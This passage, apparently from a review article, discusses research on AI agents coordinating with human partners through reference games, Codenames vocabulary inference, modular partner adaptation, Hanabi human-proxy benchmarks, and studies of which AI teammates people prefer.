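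Suppose the four descriptions have 12, 9, 5 and 3 words, and the listener understands all but the shortest. The speaker learns to prefer the 5-word description to the two longer ones because it is shorter, and to the 3-word one because the listener understands it. The speaker needs both criteria, since length alone would favor the 3-word description and success alone would give no reason to prefer 5 words to 12.

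The researchers showed the listener the pictures again in a new order before each guess to stop it from looking up an earlier description in the record, as pairs of GPT-5 copies may have done.

About 65 human listeners played with photographs and 60 with tangrams. Each played one game with the trained speaker, which was based on the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, and one with a speaker trained differently.

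| Pictures | Change in description length | Change in listeners' success |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | −41% | +16% |
| Tangrams | −29% | +27% |

*Changes from the beginning to the end of a game with the trained speaker. The abstract gives the increase for photographs as 15%.*

By the last time they saw a picture, people also responded faster to this speaker than to one trained only for success. In one game with photographs, the speaker learned to stop mentioning the kites because they didn't distinguish the target from another picture. In a game with tangrams, it dropped "with triangle tail" after the first description, and listeners still chose correctly.

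This is the strongest evidence in these studies that training can produce conventions people understand, because the listeners were people and the speaker had learned to shorten its descriptions without examples of people doing so. But the speaker still needed human-written descriptions to first learn how to describe the tangram figures, because the original model couldn't tell the figures apart well enough. Those descriptions may have given it something like the shared way of seeing the figures that GPT-5 seemed to lack.

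Greater efficiency also reduced accuracy somewhat. Listeners guessed correctly more often with the speaker trained only for success, though its descriptions were much longer. The results may also depend on the model. When Vaduguru and colleagues trained Pixtral instead, its descriptions shrank by only 13%, from 8.95 words to 7.74, in games with GPT-5-mini as listener.

A more basic limitation is that the model is always the speaker. The person can't ask a question or suggest a name, as matchers sometimes did in the 1986 tangram study, so only the person has to learn their partner's convention.

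Vaduguru and colleagues show that, within their method, training on success or cost alone was not enough to form conventions. Wang and colleagues cite this work as showing that models need explicit training on cost to form conventions. That claim is too strong, because Hua and colleagues' models learned to shorten their messages from human examples, and GPT-5 did so when prompted to.

Short messages don't help when partners have no shared history. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), 15 people tried to pick the right flag out of ten from a GPT model's description. They were right 85% of the time with descriptions of up to five words and 43% with one-word descriptions. Other language models averaged 47% with one word, so people's low score was due more to a lack of information than to a difference between people and models.

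### Working out the partner's vocabulary

An agent can try to learn which partner it has instead of preparing one strategy for every partner. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* treats training with varied partners and inference about a particular partner as complementary, and Codenames is an example of how such inference can work.

#### Trying seven vocabularies

Earlier word-vector agents had no memory, so a clue-giver whose clue had just failed could give it again on the next turn. Archibald and Brosnahan built an agent that contains seven "experts", each with its own word vectors. The agent chooses an expert each turn and uses how well the turn went to improve its next choice.

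Each outcome has a value. Finding two of the team's words without a mistake is worth 1.94, for example, while picking the assassin straight away is worth −9.74. The agent chooses the expert with the highest value of

average result + 0.5 × √(log N / n)

N is the number of turns so far, and n is the number on which the agent used that expert. The second term is a bonus for experts the agent has rarely tried. For example, if after 20 turns expert A has averaged 1.5 over 12 turns and expert B has averaged 1.4 over 4, then with natural logarithms A scores 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 and B scores 1.4 + 0.43 = 1.83, so the agent uses B next.

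The researchers tested the agent over sets of 50 games with each partner. When one of the agent's experts matched a Word2Vec clue-giver, the agent's average rating as guesser was 2.04, almost as good as the 2.08 that the matching expert achieved alone. When the researchers removed that expert, the agent's rating fell to 0.20, and the best of the six remaining experts would have achieved only 0.36. By the rating formula, the team with the matching expert would beat the team without it in about 86% of games.

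So the agent is good at finding a suitable vocabulary if it has one, but it can't create one. When none of its vocabularies matched its partner's, it still did better on average as clue-giver than the single expert with the best overall record, with a rating of 0.86 compared with 0.63. As guesser it did slightly worse than such an expert. To choose that expert in advance, a designer would need to know all the likely partners and how well each expert would do with them. The adaptive agent doesn't need this information, but it needs time to experiment, and 50 games is a lot to ask of a human partner.

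#### Updating beliefs after each guess

Bills, Blaylock and Archibald (2024), in *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy*, make better use of each turn. Their agent starts with equal belief in every vocabulary it knows, then applies Bayes' rule to each move its partner makes:

new belief in m ∝ P(move | m) × old belief in m

Here m is a possible kind of partner, and P(move | m) is the probability that such a partner would make the observed move. Suppose a clue-giver considers two vocabularies equally likely, and its partner makes a guess that has probability 0.6 under the first and 0.1 under the second. The weights are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing 0.30 by the total of 0.35 gives a probability of 0.86 for the first vocabulary. A second guess with the same probabilities raises it to 0.97.

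These beliefs affect how much risk the clue-giver takes. The agent scores 1 point for each of its team's words guessed, −9 for the assassin when the team started with nine words, and −1 for each turn used. A bold clue might find three words under the first vocabulary but lead to the assassin under the second, while a cautious clue would find two words under either.

| | Belief in first vocabulary | Expected value of bold clue | Expected value of cautious clue |
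|---|---|---|---|
| After one guess | 0.86 | 0.29 | 1 |
| After two guesses | 0.97 | 1.68 | 1 |

*Invented clues, valued by the agent's scoring rule.*

After one guess the agent should play safe, and after two it can afford the bold clue.

If a player made a move that had zero probability under every candidate vocabulary, the agent's belief in each one would drop to zero and the agent could learn nothing more. Bills and colleagues avoid this by adding random noise to the word vectors and giving every possible guess at least a small probability.

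They also use a cognitive hierarchy to model partners who reason at different depths. A level-0 guesser picks the words nearest to the clue, and a level-0 clue-giver chooses clues for such a guesser. A level-1 guesser assumes that its partner is a level-0 clue-giver and works out what the clue reveals about the other words.

Suppose the clue is "ocean, 2", and the nearest words, in order, are "wave", "beach" and "port". A level-0 clue-giver counts as many words as it safely can, so it would have said 3 if "port" belonged to the team. A level-1 guesser assumes the clue-giver plays this way, so it avoids "port" on later turns. The guesser can be wrong, because a cautious person might say 2 even when all three words belonged to the team. Bills and colleagues tested only level 1 because higher levels were difficult to implement, so their results mainly concern differences in vocabulary.

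#### What happens when none of the vocabularies is right?

Bayes' rule compares the candidate vocabularies only with each other, so the agent can become confident in one even if all of them predict the partner's guesses poorly. Suppose the partner uses a third vocabulary, and each of its guesses has probability 0.02 under the first candidate and 0.01 under the second. Each guess doubles the odds in favor of the first candidate, so after five guesses the agent is 97% sure of it.

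Bills and colleagues tested this by giving their agents four vocabularies and pairing them with eight kinds of partner, four of which used a vocabulary the agents didn't have. Each pair played 500 games. For each partner, the "best fixed" player is the agent that did best among those with only one of the four vocabularies.

| Player | Games won when its candidates include the partner's vocabulary | Games won when they don't |
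|---|---|---|
| Best fixed clue-giver | 92.6% | 71.8% |
| Bayesian clue-giver without noise | 96.0% | 76.1% |
| Bayesian clue-giver with noise | 86.0% | 87.2% |
| Best fixed guesser | 92.6% | 70.6% |
| Best Bayesian guesser | 97.5% | 53.4% |

When the clue-giver assumed noise, it chose clues that would still work if its partner's associations were slightly different. As a result, it lost some games with familiar partners that it could have won, but won far more with unfamiliar ones.

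The guesser, by contrast, did much worse than a fixed player when its partner's vocabulary was missing. A clue-giver knows which words belong to its team, so it can use each guess mostly to learn about the guesser's vocabulary. A guesser has to infer both the clue-giver's vocabulary and the intended words from the same clue. If it gets the vocabulary wrong, it will misidentify the intended words and may carry the mistake into later turns.

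Some of the unfamiliar partners were closer to the agents' own models than others. One used GloVe vectors with 100 numbers per word, while the agents had the 300-number version, and another combined Word2Vec with GloVe. The noisy clue-giver won 97% of its games with the first and 99% with the second. With FastText and ELMo, whose vectors are more distinct, it won 80% and 72%, while the best fixed clue-givers won only 61% and 54%. A person's vocabulary is probably at least as far from the candidates as ELMo's. Neither Codenames study tested human partners, which Bills and colleagues name as the next step.

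### Separating the rules from a partner's habits

A player who meets a new partner doesn't need to learn the whole game again. Shih and colleagues built this idea into an agent with one module for the task and a separate module for each partner. The agent multiplies their outputs to choose an action:

π(a | s) = task(a | s) × partner(a | z) / Z

The probability of action a in situation s is calculated by multiplying two factors. The first is the probability that the task module gives the action. The second comes from the partner module, which receives a summary z of the situation from the task module. The normalizer Z scales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers train the task module towards the average of the best replies to all the partners, so that it learns what the game itself requires.

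Suppose there are four levers, only the second and fourth give a reward, and both players must pull the same one. If half the training partners pull the second and half pull the fourth, the task module should give those two levers a probability of 0.5 each and the others zero. Combining it with a partner module that gives 0.9 to the second and 0.1 to the fourth produces final probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. For a new partner, the agent keeps the task module and starts with a new partner module. The task module already rules out the useless levers, so the agent only has to learn which of the other two this partner tends to pull.

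The researchers tested the method on lever games, a block-placing task and a one-colour version of Hanabi. In the block task, one player can see the target pattern and moves the red block, while the other can't see it and moves the blue one. Placing the red block correctly is part of the task, but using it to signal where the blue one belongs requires a convention. The version of the method that separated task and partner most strictly generally adapted fastest to new artificial partners.

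Their study with 23 pairs of people tested the method's assumption that partners carry conventions from one task to another. The partners played lever games in separate rooms and saw each other's choices only after each try. After five tries on one set of games, each pair moved on to a new set. On their first try at the new set, they matched much more often when the two good levers were the same as before than when they were new.

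No one in the study played with the AI agent. The researchers instead tested it with artificial partners built from the recorded choices, and it again adapted faster than the alternatives. But these partners reproduce choices that people made with other people, and a person might choose differently after seeing how an AI agent plays.

The agent also has to detect when it has a new partner, and then play and train with that partner. Language models have an advantage here because the conversation can serve as a record of the partner's habits, as it did for Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker.

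Shih and colleagues also assume that a partner's choices in different situations are independent. This suits their lever games but would be a poor assumption for language. A person who calls the back of a car the "boot" probably calls the front the "bonnet", and an agent that treated the two as unrelated would have to learn each word separately. The Bayesian Codenames agents assume that choices are related, so a single guess can change what they expect for every word on the board. They learn faster when a candidate vocabulary fits their partner, but real people will match some parts of a vocabulary and not others.

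## What can a cross-play score say about a model's promise as a human partner?

When a model scores badly with people, it may be playing badly or playing well in a way that people can't follow. A more capable model would solve the first problem but not necessarily the second.

### Low skill or a poor match?

To separate the two, researchers need scores for human pairs, AI pairs and mixed pairs on the same task. Jones and colleagues report all three for their tangram game. In the last block, human pairs found the right figure 93% of the time, pairs of GPT-5 copies 99%, and mixed pairs about 70%.

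Suppose that skill alone produced these scores, and that each kind of player adds a fixed amount to accuracy as director, d, and another as matcher, m:

- Human pairs: d(human) + m(human) = 93
- AI pairs: d(AI) + m(AI) = 99

Players in this game took turns as director, so a mixed pair should score half the sum of all four amounts, or (93 + 99)/2 = 96%. The mixed pairs scored only about 70%. Even if a pair could do only as well as the weaker kind of player, they would have reached 93%. Low skill can't explain such a large shortfall, so the partners must have been a poor match.

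In the first block, by contrast, GPT-5 did about as badly with a copy of itself as with a person, so its low skill alone could explain the mixed pairs' score.

Recognising repeated descriptions may have helped the AI pairs reach 99%, but that is still a way GPT-5 works better with its copies than with people. Jones and colleagues also had 59 of their 168 recruits (35%) drop out, for example because they or their partner disconnected. If people who struggled with GPT-5 were more likely to leave, the true figure for mixed pairs would be below 70%.

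Partners can be a poor match even when they share the same conventions. In Zeng and colleagues' basket game, GPT-5.2 directed people much less successfully than it directed its own copy, perhaps partly because people didn't give it the constant confirmations that may have helped it keep track of where it was in the task.

A replay can't supply this contrast because it covers only one mixed pairing. When Lupu and colleagues replayed human Decrypto games, models decoded people's hints, but people didn't decode models' hints. The calculation above needs both pairings, since a model may be good in one role and poor in the other. The AI pairs' scores can't replace the missing pairing, because models gave each other much easier hints. A model that misinterprets human hints may have different associations from people, or it may just be worse at hard hints.

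### Live play, replays and proxies

| Evidence | Can the partner adapt? | Cost | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live play with people | Yes, during a game and between games | High for every new test | These people and this model can do this task together |
| Replayed human messages | No | One set of recordings, then only computing | The model can interpret messages that people wrote for each other |
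| Play with human proxies | Partly: a proxy can respond to earlier moves but doesn't learn between games | Many recorded games and a long training run, then only computing | The agent can play with a program that imitates a particular group of people |

The main obstacle to live play is time. For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) paid only $350 in total for a study with 29 people, but each session took 1.5 to 2.5 hours, and they compared just two agents. A proxy can play thousands of games with every new agent, so researchers have good reason to want one that behaves like a person.

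### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) presents a public test built around human proxies for Hanabi. A Hanabi team builds five stacks of cards, one for each colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for each card in them. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint token to point out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. The third misplayed card ends the game, and in this test the team then scores zero.

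#### How they built the proxies

The researchers collected 147,621 games from hanab.live, 101,096 with two players and 46,525 with three. The players followed the H-Group conventions, a published collection of strategies that players learn and combine as they improve.

Dizdarević and colleagues first used behavioural cloning, in which a neural network learns to predict each human move from everything the player has seen. The clones played badly in unfamiliar situations. When the three-player clones played with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 71% of games.

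The researchers then let the clones improve through self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human habits. The training minimises

(1 − λ) × game loss + λ × D(clone, proxy)

The game loss falls as the agent learns to score more points. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the proxy's probabilities for the possible moves differ from the clone's and is zero when they are identical. If the clone would give a hint with probability 0.8 and play a card with probability 0.2, while the proxy assigns each a probability of 0.5, then D = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3.

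This produced four proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player proxies average 22.6 and 23.0 points out of 25, close to the human average of 23.1, and the three-player proxies average 20.9 and 21.2. All four score zero in fewer than 1% of games.

#### Do the proxies play like people?

In games they hadn't trained on, the two-player proxies' top-ranked move matched the human move 63% of the time, and the three-player proxies' top-ranked move matched it about 44% of the time. The clones had done 3 to 8 percentage points better, so the extra training made the proxies somewhat less human-like. The human move was among a two-player proxy's four top-ranked moves 95% of the time. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did, and had about as much information about the cards they played. In one game the researchers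 analysed move by move, the proxies followed the H-Group conventions on 88% of turns.

A separate experiment supports using the penalty. An agent trained without it played well with its own copy but badly with the clone it started from. The agent predicted only 33% of human moves, compared with 67% for the clone.

These checks compare the proxies with recorded games. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate validation would be to have people play with the proxies, and they leave that to future work.

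#### The test and its first results

The researchers released 3,079 human games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. They keep the remaining games and the proxies private, and developers can reach the proxies only through an online interface. A developer registers an agent in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games for each number of players. An optional second part tests how well the agent predicts human moves in unseen games.

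The table shows the mean scores that Dizdarević and colleagues published in June 2025, with medians in brackets.

| Agent | Human games used in training | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 (22) | – |
| Best reply to a clone | 1,000 | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
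| Same method as the proxies | 1,000 | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | None added | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None added | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
| Clone | 1,000 | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
| *Proxies with their own kind* | All | 22.76 (23) | 20.86 (21) |
| *Best reply to a clone of all the games* | All | 22.59 (23) | 18.80 (19) |

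With two players, off-belief learning did best, without training on any human games. The "best reply" agent, which trained with a clone as its partner, came close to the proxies' score when the clone had learned from all the human games, but not when it had learned from only 1,000. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that current methods make poor use of small sets of human games.

Predicting people and playing well with them were very different skills. Of the agents limited to the released games, the clone predicted human moves best but was the worst partner. The off-belief learning agent predicted them less well but scored ten times as much as the clone in two-player games.

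#### DeepSeek-R1's scores

DeepSeek-R1 was the only language model tested, and it had no special training for Hanabi. It received the rules and the game state in plain English, and in one version also a description of the basic H-Group conventions. With two players, the description raised its average score from 5.43 to 9.91, so lacking the conventions may have been part of its problem. But the conventions are also good general advice for playing, and with three players the description made almost no difference.

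With the conventions, R1's median score with two players was zero, which means that at least half of its games ended with a third mistake. Its average was still 9.91, so the remaining games must have averaged about 20 points, nearly as good as off-belief learning.

These scores are weak evidence for several reasons. R1 played only 100 games in each version, while other agents played 1,000, so its narrow first place with three players could easily be due to chance. In some three-player games, the tested agent also controls two of the three seats, which makes those games partly self-play. The printed three-player prompt for R1 also swaps two numbers, giving the team three hint tokens and eight lives instead of eight hint tokens and three lives. Later lines imply the right numbers, so the prompt contradicts itself. If R1 played as though it had eight lives, it would have taken too many risks.

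The results also don't include a score for R1 playing with copies of itself, so we can't tell whether it was a poor match for the proxies or just poor at Hanabi. R1 is an early-2025 model, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

### Which conventions survive copying?

A proxy could resemble people in most situations and still lack some of their conventions. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) tested this in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* by measuring the convention gap, which is how much less often a player's cards fail than the literal information predicts. If the predicted failure rate is 40% and the actual rate is 5%, the gap is 35 percentage points, presumably because the partners infer more from the hints than their literal meaning.

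Human players have a larger gap than agents trained with off-belief learning, mainly because of indirect hints. In what the H-Group calls a finesse, a player hints at one card to get their partner to play a different one. In one set of human games, players played an unhinted card 193 times just after seeing a colour hint touch another card. Based on literal information alone, 70% of those plays should have failed, but only 6% did.

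Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released. The clone was fragile and scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so they paired it with an off-belief learning agent instead. The table gives the convention gap in percentage points.

| Situation in which the player plays a card | People | Clone of people |
|---|---|---|
| A colour hint has just touched it, and it is the newest card | 51 to 52 | 59.9 |
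| A colour hint has just touched a different card | 61.3 | −5.7 |
| A number hint has just touched a different card | 41.1 | −8.1 |
| No hint has touched it, and it is the newest card | 48.8 | −32.0 |
| No hint has touched it, and it is an older card | 43.2 | −17.6 |

The clone kept the common convention that a colour hint means "play this card", which the off-belief learning agents also use, but it lost the benefit of rarer human conventions. When it played a new card that no hint had touched, it failed 95.5% of the time. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that the clone learned to play such cards but not when people play them, which they attribute to the small number of examples. A clone of an off-belief learning agent, trained on the same amount of data, kept most of that agent's conventions.

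Another possible explanation for the human clone's lower score is that its partner hardly ever uses indirect hints. If the clone had learned the finesse correctly, it would respond to some ordinary hints by playing a card that its partner never meant, and those plays would fail. The clone of the off-belief learning agent did better with this partner, but it had learned the partner's own conventions, so its score doesn't rule this out. Pairing the human clone with one of Dizdarević and colleagues' proxies would be a fairer test.

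These results also don't show that the proxies in the challenge lack the finesse, because the clone had far less training data. In the released two-player games, about 1% of plays follow a colour hint to a different card. At about 23 successful plays per game, 1,700 games contain roughly 400 examples, while the 101,096 two-player games should contain about 25,000. Fukushima and Puphal found that clones of the off-belief learning agent kept more of its conventions as the data grew, but this leaves open whether a clone trained on the full set would keep the rare human conventions. The self-play stage might also weaken them, since it allows some drift from human habits.

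Even a perfect copy would represent only the people in the data. An agent that passes this test with a copy of players who have studied the H-Group conventions might still baffle someone who learned Hanabi last week. The recorded games may also leave out some of the play that follows when a game goes badly. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) notes that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach. A human partner may also stop trying out of annoyance, which a proxy never feels.

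### A good score with a partner nobody wants

In Siu and colleagues' study, each person played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions. Participants didn't know which was which. Scores with the two agents didn't differ significantly (p = 0.709), though a study with 29 people could have missed a modest difference.

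People nevertheless clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. One complained of the Other-Play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". People favored SmartBot on seven of the eight questions that compared the agents directly. The eighth, about mental workload, showed no clear preference, and some people found the Other-Play agent undemanding because they had given up on working with it.

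The 19 players who considered themselves experienced rated the Other-Play agent lower than the ten novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge less useful. If so, tests with novices could miss the problem, even though experts may be the first to use such systems at work.

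People can like agents that learn. In a larger follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, 241 people each played with two of eight agents and rated them as teammates. Agents trained with off-belief learning were among the highest rated. The table shows how closely several scores tracked those ratings. One agent moved at random and did badly on nearly everything, which makes most of the correlations look stronger.

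| Score | Correlation with rating, all agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| With the human partner | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play with other kinds of agent | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line fit explains. Without the random agent, people's scores with an agent explain only about 4% of the variation in their ratings of it, and the agent's cross-play scores with other kinds of agent explain almost none. The last two rows then cover only seven agents, so replacing a few of them could change these correlations substantially.

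Obvious mistakes seem to explain some of the dislike. Participants could press a button when their partner made a questionable move. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the information available to the agent already showed that the card would fail. A team may lose one life to such a mistake and still finish the game well, so the mistake can damage trust more than it damages the score.

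The follow-up also suggests that human proxies are a better guide than other AI agents. The Other-Play agent had the highest average score with other kinds of agent, 16.4, while the strongest off-belief learning agent averaged 13.5. But people rated the off-belief learning agent higher, and off-belief learning also scored higher with Dizdarević and colleagues' proxies, at 21.04 compared with 13.91 for Other-Play. This is only one comparison, and the two studies used different versions of Other-Play.

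A joint score therefore doesn't show whether people trust the agent, understand it, or would choose to work with it again. It also doesn't show which partner adapted to the other. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires to measure how cooperative a partner seems, using data from 409 people in three studies. In one study, 94 people each played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent, so the ratings include the comparison with a human partner that Siu and colleagues lacked.

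### From games to work

Games are useful because they isolate misunderstandings between partners. In most joint work, a bad result could come from poor writing, missing facts or an unclear goal, and people may disagree about whether the result was bad. A tangram game has one right figure, so researchers can count errors and trace many of them to a particular misunderstanding. Hanabi restricts communication so tightly that a partner's moves and hints are almost the only things a player has to interpret.

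That restriction is also the main reason to doubt that the results carry over. People who work together can ask what a word means, correct a misunderstanding, or agree on a code beforehand. Siu and colleagues note that Hanabi players, too, commonly agree on conventions before a game and review their play afterwards, which the experiments didn't allow. A model that fails to guess a person's code might do well after a one-sentence explanation.

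But pairs that are allowed to talk don't always sort out their misunderstandings. Zeng and colleagues' pairs could converse freely, and people still did worse and worse with GPT-5.2 as director. Free conversation solves the problem only if the model detects confusion and responds to it, and that ability is also worth testing.

People may also learn a model's habits. In Siu and colleagues' study, scores rose between the first and second sets of games. The researchers attribute this to people adapting their play, though practice at the game itself could have the same effect. Someone who uses the same assistant every day has far more time to adapt than a participant in a one-hour study. But repetition alone isn't always enough, since mixed pairs in the tangram game reached only about 70% after 50 rounds.

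Games can also make a model seem like a better partner than it would be at work. Players in Jones and colleagues' study learned the right answer after every choice, but an office worker who misreads a request may not find out for weeks.

How far a result carries over to other tasks probably depends on what it measures. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* argues that people will dislike obviously bad moves in many kinds of task, but that a preference for variety may be less general. In Hanabi, people tended to prefer agents that used a wider range of actions, but on a production line they might want a partner that does the same thing every time.

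Only a direct test could show whether these arguments are right. Researchers would have to measure how well many models do with people in a game, and then how well the same models do with people on a task such as planning a trip or editing a report. Jones and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues, and Siu and colleagues each measured performance in a single game, so their results can't show whether game scores correlate with scores on other tasks. With seven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, while about 30 models would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.5 most of the time.
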